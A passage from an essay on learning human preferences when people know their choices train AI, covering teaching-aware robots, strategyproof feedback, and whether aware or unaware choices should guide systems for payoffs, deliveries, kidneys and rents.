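Milli and Dragan prove that in any game where person and robot share the same payoff, the four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. The person teaches and the robot expects teaching.
2. The person teaches and the robot is literal.
3. Both are literal.
4. The person is literal and the robot expects teaching.

With a person who teaches, a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as a literal robot, because it makes the best response to a teacher. A literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because teaching, under the paper's definition, never makes a literal robot do worse. With a literal person, a literal robot does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because it makes the best response to a literal person. Wrongly assuming that people teach is therefore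 at least as bad as wrongly assuming that they do not.

The proof assumes that teaching helps a literal learner, but in the $3 example it doesn't. If a learner that uses the unaware rates guesses each person's type from one answer, it is right 65% of the time when people are unaware and 60% when they are aware. After many answers, it labels anyone who rejects more than about 34% of the time as fair-minded, which includes every aware person. A learner that uses the aware rates has a threshold of about 71%, so it labels every unaware person as selfish. Each learner ends up right half the time when its rates don't match the people it is judging. Neither mistake is safer, so a developer whose notice makes people exaggerate cannot rely on the ranking.

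Milli and Dragan also tested their theory on the paths from the coloured-tile experiment. As they predicted, a robot that expected teaching did worse with people who were only doing the task than a literal robot did with people who were showing how to do it. To their surprise, the literal robot also did slightly better than the robot that expected teaching when people were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant.

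Part of the explanation is that people differ. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those demonstrating it. In simulations where 70% of people taught, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The robot that expected teaching was still more accurate, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

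A mixture of the teaching and literal models predicted the teachers' paths far better than either model alone, but a robot that used the mixture was no better at working out which tiles were safe. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict behaviour better without inferring preferences better. Suppose only one kind of person ever gives a certain signal. A model that gets the frequency of that signal badly wrong will predict behaviour poorly, but it will still correctly identify which kind of person gave it. Inference depends on how the model interprets signals that both kinds of people give. A developer should therefore test whether her learner can infer the preferences of people whose preferences she has measured separately, and not only how well it predicts their next choice.

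### Newer work on teaching and steering

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply directly to Milli and Dragan. They describe a person and a robot who build one of two shapes from blocks. With two blocks to go, the first shape needs both at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. If the person wants the first shape, she puts her block at the side. A literal robot knows that someone who wanted the second shape would have done the same half the time, so a prior probability b for the first shape rises only to

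2b ÷ (1 + b).

If b starts at 20%, it rises to 33%. The robot still assigns the second shape a higher probability, so it builds that one, and the person could not have prevented this. A robot that expects to be taught infers that someone who wanted the second shape would have put her block on top to avoid confusion. It correctly concludes that she wants the first shape, and its confidence approaches certainty as the rate of mistakes it assumes she makes falls.

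Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot that expects people to teach it is more responsive to them, even when its model of them is inaccurate. They support this with theory and the block example, but no human participants. Their result also requires that the person have a separate signal for each goal and lose nothing by sending it. An ultimatum responder has only two signals. One of them costs her $3, and fair-minded and selfish people may both send that one.

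Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study how a person and an assistant could learn to understand each other over many rounds. They give the first efficient methods with a guarantee, which is that in the long run the pair will get at least about 63% of the reward that the best possible pair of strategies would get. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, assuming that two classes of computational problem are different, as most experts believe. The guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed learning method too, which an app's users won't do.

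Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models people who choose sensibly whether to open something but then impulsively spend too long on it. To teach a recommender what they really want, they have to skip tempting items they would partly enjoy. This is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and the others end up serving the recommender's objective of keeping them engaged. Shirali shows that adding a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, makes teaching the recommender worthwhile for less far-sighted users too.

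The money-splitting app could borrow this idea by adding an "unfair offer" button beside "Accept" and "Reject". A responder could then take her $2 and still teach the AI, which might bring her decisions to accept closer to those she would make if she didn't know she was training it. The developers would have to test this, because some people would probably press the button and reject the offer as well.

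### What the learner has to know about its teachers

An AI that treats people's behaviour as teaching needs a model of what they believe about its training. A responder may reject a $3 offer to make the AI offer more, or to teach it to reject low offers itself. The players in the 2023 ultimatum game did not know how the AI would learn, so an AI trained on their answers would have to infer which lesson each person intended.

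People can also be wrong about what the learner already knows. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, had people teach a virtual agent a rule for sorting cards. One version of the agent estimated its teacher's mistaken beliefs about what it had learned and corrected them, for example by telling the teacher that another rule was still possible. In data from 30 people, these corrections led to significantly more informative teaching.

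The problem grows when many people teach the same system. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) simulated teachers who chose examples for a robot. A robot whose teacher knew exactly what it had learned needed about half as many rounds as one that chose its own questions. Four teachers who took turns without seeing each other's lessons lost part of this advantage because they repeated things the robot already knew. In a study with 101 people, the robot learned slightly more if it first told teachers something that corrected their understanding of it. Similarly, if thousands of users of the money-splitting app believe that the AI still treats $2 as fair, they may all keep teaching it that $2 is unfair when it has already learned this.

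Differences between people matter for the $3 example too. If only 30% of people read the notice and the rest behave as if unaware, a rejection should raise the probability of fair-mindedness to 65%. A learner would estimate 57% if it assumed everyone was aware, and 71% if it assumed nobody was. The developer therefore needs to know how many people are teaching as well as how they teach.

The last difficulty is that the teacher and the system may have different goals. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the robot works for the person who teaches it, so she gains when it infers her preferences correctly. A responder who teaches on behalf of strangers may prefer the system to get her preferences wrong. Suppose she wants it to act as if her dislike of unfairness were 0.93 when it is really 0.5. If the learner takes her choices at face value, she can refuse anything below $3.25. If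 it assumes that teaching is worth $1.50 to her, she has to refuse anything below about $3.78, so a learner that discounts exaggeration gives people who know this a reason to exaggerate more.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the property that would remove this incentive. A training method is strategyproof if no one whose preferences it learns from can gain by misreporting them, whatever the others report. A weaker version allows each person a small gain.

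People can teach a system on behalf of others without hurting anyone. In the model by Fedorova and colleagues, readers who exaggerate their ratings to help others leave no user worse off, partly because each user gets a separate recommendation. The money-splitting system, however, must choose one split for two people. If responders teach it to offer $4 instead of $3, each proposer whose $3 offer would have been accepted loses $1.

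## Whether aware behaviour is a distortion or the better thing to learn from

Developers who randomise notices, dilute people's influence or model their teaching are usually trying to find out how people behave when they don't know they are training AI. It isn't obvious that they should want this. If a responder accepts offers of at least $2.50 when she is unaware of the training, but at least $3.25 when she is aware of it, the developers of a system that will split $10 between strangers have to decide which figure to use. There is a serious argument for each.

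### The argument that awareness distorts

1. A system that learns from people's choices should serve the preferences they act on when nothing else depends on the choice.
2. When a person knows that her choice trains an AI, something else does depend on it, namely what the AI learns.
3. Her aware choices therefore misstate the preferences that the system should serve.

The first premise is attractive because it leaves people to judge what is good for them. The economist John Harsanyi called this preference autonomy. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), he held that the ultimate test of what is good for someone can only be "his own wants and his own preferences". A developer who uses the $3.25 because it sounds fairer is acting on what the responder wanted to teach, but may be ignoring what she would want if the system were dividing money for her.

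The ultimatum experiments support the second premise, since people rejected unfair offers more often when they knew about the training. But the notice may have made some of them think harder about fairness and change their minds, in which case the choices they made knowing about the training would accurately reflect what they now prefer.

The first premise is harder to defend. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) objected to using a single ranking of options to describe a person's choices, interests, welfare and idea of what should be done. He thought a choice could be a compromise between several considerations, with the person's own welfare only one of them. He proposed that people have several rankings and can also rank those rankings, for instance by how moral they are.

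On Sen's view, the notice may lead a responder to act on a different preference ranking that she already held. Removing the notice does not reveal a pure preference. Without it, she may accept $2.50 because her gas bill is due, or reject $2 because she hates feeling like a pushover.

If people accept low offers because they have bills to pay, a system that learns from them will propose low offers to people who are short of money. Those people could fairly object that they tolerated these offers but never approved of them.

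Harsanyi did not take behaviour at face value either. He distinguished a person's manifest preferences from her true preferences. Manifest preferences show in what she does and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He thought that only true preferences should count in deciding what is good for society. People can reasonably ask a system not to treat their habits as their true preferences.

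Harsanyi also wanted to exclude all antisocial preferences, including envy and resentment. This creates a problem for anyone who uses the ultimatum game to learn social preferences. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 may object to unfairness on principle, or she may resent the other player's $8. Her choice looks the same either way. If she acted from resentment, Harsanyi would want the system to ignore her choice, even though she didn't know it would train an AI.

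### The argument that aware choices are better evidence

1. The system will decide for other people.
2. It should therefore follow people's views about how such a system ought to decide, which can differ from what they would take for themselves.
3. A person who knows that she is training the system chooses with that question in mind.
4. Her aware choices are therefore better evidence of what the system should do.

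Several philosophers and economists have defended the distinction in the second premise. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), Harsanyi distinguished a person's subjective preferences, which guide her actual choices, from her ethical preferences, which she has when she considers everyone's interests impartially. He added in the 1977 essay that people may adopt this impartial attitude only very rarely.

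The philosopher Mark Sagoff made a similar distinction between consumers and citizens in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988). He asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California's Sierra Nevada. Many would have enjoyed skiing there and few wanted to hike in the wilderness, yet nearly all opposed the resort. An economist could have used what they would pay for lift tickets to predict how busy the resort would be, but not whether they thought Disney should build it.

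A responder deciding whether to take $2 is like Sagoff's skier. Telling her that a system will learn from her answer invites her to think like a citizen, but she is still a consumer because her own $2 is at stake. Her $3.25 therefore reflects both what she would accept for herself and what she wants the system to learn.

The data also mix people who read the notice with people who don't. If 30% of users read it and have a cut-off of $3.25, while everyone else stays at $2.50, the average cut-off is about $2.73. This average is neither what people accept when they are unaware nor what anyone thinks the system should offer. Only the people who read the notice move the average, and nobody chose them to represent the rest.

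### Cheap gestures and quick reactions

Even people who do think like citizens may do so carelessly if they lose nothing by it. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky made this argument about elections in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). Suppose a tax would cost a voter $500, and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether it passes. Voting for the tax then costs her an expected twentieth of a cent. If supporting a good cause is worth even a penny to her, she will vote for the tax, though she might reject it if the decision were hers alone. Brennan and Lomasky compared such voting to cheering for a team.

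In the 2023 experiments by Treiman and colleagues, rejecting an unfair offer of $2 cost the participant an expected 0.4 cents. Many people would pay that much to feel fair, but they might teach the AI something different if each rejection cost them the full $2.

But the Frankfurt dictator experiments don't fit the idea that people who train AI are only cheering. When 99 other people's choices also trained the algorithm, a dictator's own choices had less effect on what it would later pay her, so generosity cost her less and cheering should have become more attractive. Instead, dictators became more selfish, as if having less influence gave them less reason to take care.

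A low price also makes impartial judgement easier. Someone who has to give up $2 to express a view about fairness will let her own need for the money affect what she expresses. Jurors are not supposed to have a financial stake in their verdicts for the same reason. So a developer who raises the stakes to screen out empty gestures also brings back the self-interest she hoped to avoid.

A more serious problem is how people choose when they know they are training AI. Treiman and colleagues concluded in 2025 that people who train AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation. If a person rejects an offer of $2 because it feels wrong, and would have rejected it whatever the AI was for, she hasn't considered how a system should treat strangers, so her choice is weak evidence of her considered view.

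An intuition can still come from earlier thought. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, the philosopher R. M. Hare described two levels of moral thinking. At one level, people follow general principles so ingrained that breaking them feels repugnant. At the other, they reason carefully about which principles to have. Someone who recoils from a $2 offer may be applying a principle that she, or the people who raised her, had good reasons to adopt.

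Hare thought that such principles should suit the situations people actually meet. People have a lifetime of practice dealing with greedy individuals, but almost none training a system that will make a million offers. Rejecting a bad deal often teaches a greedy person to behave better, but an AI that learns to reject bad deals for its users may leave them without the money. The intuition is therefore good evidence about how to deal with a greedy person, but much poorer evidence about how to train an AI.

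### Whether impartiality matters more than awareness

Harsanyi had a precise way of finding out what someone impartially prefers. She should choose between two societies as if she had an equal chance of being any of the people in them. If their levels of utility would be U₁ to Uₙ, her expected utility is

(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) ÷ n,

so a rational chooser picks the society with the higher average. He published the idea in 1953 and extended it in 1955. The philosopher John Rawls later developed his similar veil of ignorance independently, but he reached a different conclusion, that people behind the veil would protect whoever ended up worst off.

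In a game with two players, Harsanyi's test implies equal weights on both payoffs, so α and β should both be 0.5. In Klockmann and colleagues' experiment, dictators who might receive a future recipient's payoff had a β close to 0.5 when they were ahead (0.51), but an α of only 0.25 when they were behind.

Judging from the reported standard errors, the risk of swapped payoffs reduced selfish choices by about 1.4 standard deviations in games where the players' interests conflicted. That is at least twice the effect of awareness on rejections in the 2023 ultimatum experiments.

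This suggests that making people imagine both positions may matter more than telling them about AI. The comparison is rough because the two games differ, the Frankfurt experiments had no unaware group, and self-interest explains some of the dictators' change.

A developer who wants impartial choices can get them without telling people that their choices train AI. A lab could ask volunteers to divide $10 between two strangers, or to choose a split before a coin toss decides which share is theirs. An experiment could compare these volunteers with people who know which share is theirs when they choose, and give half of each group a notice about training. If the notice changed little among the impartial volunteers, the argument for aware choices would mainly be an argument for asking questions that make people impartial.

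### Recommendations trained on what people ideally want

The best evidence that the question matters comes from news recommendations. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first asked 898 people to rate 52 social media posts of news articles by how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They then used the answers to train one set of models to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

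They then recruited 6,488 new people, who responded to 42 of the posts and received one recommendation from the remaining ten articles. Chance decided whether it came from the models of actual preferences, from the models of ideal preferences or from a random draw. Everyone read the recommended article in the end, whether or not they had chosen to. The two kinds of model disagreed about what to recommend to 2,504 people. In that group, the models of ideal preferences picked an article of personal finance tips more often than one about a paternity scandal, and the models of actual preferences did the opposite. The main comparison covers these people:

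| Outcome | Recommended by actual preferences | Recommended by ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who got recommendations based on their ideal preferences were also willing to pay more for the service. A company that counted clicks would choose the models of actual preferences, and a company that asked people afterwards would probably choose the models of ideal preferences. Khambatta and colleagues accept that neither kind of model is better in every way.

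These results count against the premise that a system should always serve the preferences people act on. They give only limited support to learning from the choices people make when they know their behaviour trains AI. People described their ideals because the researchers asked about them, and awareness of training played no part. They were also choosing their own reading, and what someone ideally wants for herself is not the same as what she thinks a system should do to others.

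Later studies found similar gaps on social media. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked 806 Twitter users whether they wanted to see tweets like those in their feeds. Users placed less value on the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked than on those from a chronological feed. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values of 715 American users with the posts on X (formerly Twitter). Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their stated values (average correlation 0.30), while posts that the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them (correlation −0.15).

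Epstein and colleagues also found that people's likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well, but their replies did not, possibly because people reply to posts that annoy them. A developer who dislikes learning from impulses can therefore still learn from behaviour by giving more weight to actions that people take deliberately, such as deciding whom to follow.

People's considered preferences can still be partisan, though. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked about 20 tweets per person by what that person said they wanted to see, the new feeds contained less anger and hostility. But almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own political side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The researchers had few tweets to choose from, so a larger pool might have given a better result.

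### What a household will accept

The argument that awareness distorts behaviour should be strongest when a system only has to make predictions. Suppose the grocery company wants to predict the smallest credit for which a household will move its delivery from Friday to Saturday. A household that would accept €2 if it didn't know about the training holds out for €3, hoping to teach the app to pay more. For this prediction, the extra euro looks like an error.

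Whether aware behaviour is a distortion depends on what households will know when the system is running. If the company trains the model once and then stops, households will no longer have a reason to try to influence it, and €2 is the better prediction, apart from any habits that remain. But if the company keeps training on their answers, it has to keep telling them, and households that read the notice will go on refusing €2 and holding out for €3. Valid data show how people behave under the conditions in which the system will operate, and those conditions may include a notice.

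The company can accurately predict what a household will accept and still not know what it should pay. A household that badly needs the money might accept 50 cents. If the system offers every household its minimum, it will pay poor households less than rich ones for the same favour. The company needs a reason to think this is acceptable, and it can't get one from records of what households accept.

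### Who should get a kidney

A volunteer who chooses which of two patients should get a kidney gains nothing from the choice, so the notice has no private preference to distort. If she thinks the patients are imaginary, she may treat the task as a puzzle. Knowing that a hospital will use her answers gives her a reason to take it seriously. Of the three systems, this one has the strongest case for treating aware choices as the right data.

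Impartiality alone doesn't settle who should get a kidney. Suppose only one is available, and two patients will die soon without it. It would give a 60-year-old ten more years or a 30-year-old eight. If the older patient gets it, the two live to 70 and 30, an average of 50. If the younger patient gets it, they live to 60 and 38, an average of 49. Someone who imagined an equal chance of being either patient, and valued every year of life equally, would choose the older one. Someone who wanted to protect the person with the shorter life would choose the younger. Rawls intended his principle for society's basic institutions, not for single transplants. Both choices are impartial, so even a volunteer who takes her role seriously has to decide between them, and her quick answers about pairs of patients may not show that she ever did.

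It also matters who answers. Harsanyi thought that people compare others' welfare by imagining themselves in those people's place, and he admitted that they can be quite wrong when they know little about the person. *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) reports such an error in views about AI systems that decide welfare claims faster than public servants but wrongly reject more people. In a British study of 1,462 people, benefit claimants were less willing to accept the AI than non-claimants, by an average of 5.7 points on a 100-point scale. Non-claimants who guessed claimants' answers overestimated their willingness by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid for accurate guesses. They had apparently noticed only about a quarter of the difference. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants showed no reliable error.

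Those gaps are small, and the study was about benefits, not transplants. But healthy volunteers vastly outnumber people with kidney failure, so an average would mostly reflect what healthy people imagine patients want. A hospital that relied on aware volunteers would need to make sure patients were well represented among them.

### What rent to charge

Now suppose that ten large landlords in a city use the same system to set rents. The system proposes a rent for each flat, the landlords accept or change it, and the system learns from their choices. One landlord has 100 flats at $1,500 a month, which bring in $150,000. If she alone raised the rent to $1,600, she would lose ten tenants to her competitors and earn $144,000. If all ten landlords charged $1,600, she would lose only two tenants and earn $156,800.

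She keeps the rent at $1,500 when she doesn't know that the system learns from her, but has a reason to enter $1,600 when she does. She loses $6,000 a month while she is teaching the system and gains $6,800 a month after it applies what it learned to the others. The $1,600 is no longer a competitive rent but an attempt to raise rents across the city, which might also break competition law.

The landlord is thinking about what the system should do, as the argument for aware choices requires, but she has a financial interest in the answer. The tenants who will pay have no part in the training. The ultimatum players trained even an AI they would never encounter to be fair, but businesses might not do the same when the sums are large.

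The rents a landlord sets without knowing that they train an AI are more useful than the ones she sets knowing it, but only for estimating what flats rent for when landlords compete. They don't show whether tenants can afford the rent or whether it is fair, and a landlord who charges $1,500 hasn't expressed a view on either.

### Why prediction and prescription need different data

Both arguments go wrong by assuming that a system has one proper target. A designer who wants to predict behaviour and a designer who wants to know what a system ought to do need different data, and each of them has to say which she means before anyone can call the data biased:

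| System | What the designer wants to know | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery credits | What households will accept | Choices made under the conditions in which the system will run |
| Kidney allocation | Which patients should come first | Considered judgements from informed people, including patients, who know how the hospital will use them |
| Rents, as a forecast | What flats fetch when landlords compete | Rents set by landlords who have no prospect of influencing each other's |
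| Rents, as a policy | What landlords ought to charge | The law, and the views of tenants as well as landlords |

Many systems need to learn both people's impartial judgements and what they want for themselves. In Harsanyi's theory, impartial judgement determines how to combine people's interests, but those interests come from what each person wants for her own life. Suppose the grocery company has one Friday slot left and wants it to go to whoever needs it more. The slot is worth €6 to Ana, who works on Saturdays, and €4 to Ben. Ana knows that her answer trains the system and wants the system to be considerate, so she offers to give up the slot for €3. If the system treats that figure as a measure of her need, it gives the slot to Ben.

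Ana loses because she was considerate, and the system fails to do what she was trying to teach it. Where possible, the company should learn how much people need a slot from choices they make without trying to teach the system anything. It should learn separately how people think it ought to rank those needs, because a single question with a notice attached gives unclear answers about both.

Separating predictions of behaviour from people's views of what is fair would also make the company's role clearer. A company that says it predicts behaviour has to defend how it uses the predictions. If it says it follows people's views of what is fair, customers can ask whose views it collected and whether those people knew what they were deciding.

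### Asking people for the rules

A developer who wants to know what a system should do could ask people directly. Someone who answers "How should we decide who gets the last Friday slot?" knows what her answer is for, so the developer has no hidden purpose to disclose and no unaware answer to recover. Klockmann and colleagues reach a related conclusion from their dictator experiments. They note that most people are not ideal models of ethical behaviour, and suggest giving machines explicit ethical rules instead of only aggregating what individuals do.

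In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to design a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants favoured accurate and diverse sources, although they often engaged with low-quality posts themselves. They also balanced these values against what would interest that person. The researchers had excluded four people whose behaviour matched what they said they wanted, so the study shows how people reason about a gap between the two, but not how common it is.

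*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) warns that replacing behaviour with stated preferences is no solution, because people often know which of two things they prefer without knowing why. A volunteer might say that only medical need should decide who gets a kidney, but consistently choose the patient with children. She may have misdescribed her principle, or she may be failing to live up to it. A developer who has only her stated rule, or only her choices, can't tell which.

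Asking people for a rule also doesn't remove self-interest. The ten landlords could sincerely answer "maximise revenue". Nor does asking ensure that people have made the sacrifices they recommend. Someone who says everybody should give up Friday slots to households without cars may never have had to give up one of her own.

A better method is to let people test their rules on cases and revise either the rule or their judgement of the case, whichever seems wrong. Rawls called this seeking reflective equilibrium. Suppose a volunteer proposes that the youngest patient should always get the kidney. The developer shows her that this rule would favour a 30-year-old who would live one more year over a 35-year-old who would live another twenty. She can keep the rule and accept the result, or add an exception for large differences in survival. After a dozen such cases, the developer has a rule that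 the volunteer recognises as hers and the judgements that led her to it.

The developer should then check that the system applies the rule as the people who wrote it intended. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes such a test for social media, in which people try to distinguish their ordinary feed from one re-ranked by values that matter to them. Volunteers who wrote a rule for allocating kidneys could look at a sample of the system's decisions and say which ones they would not defend to the patient who was passed over.
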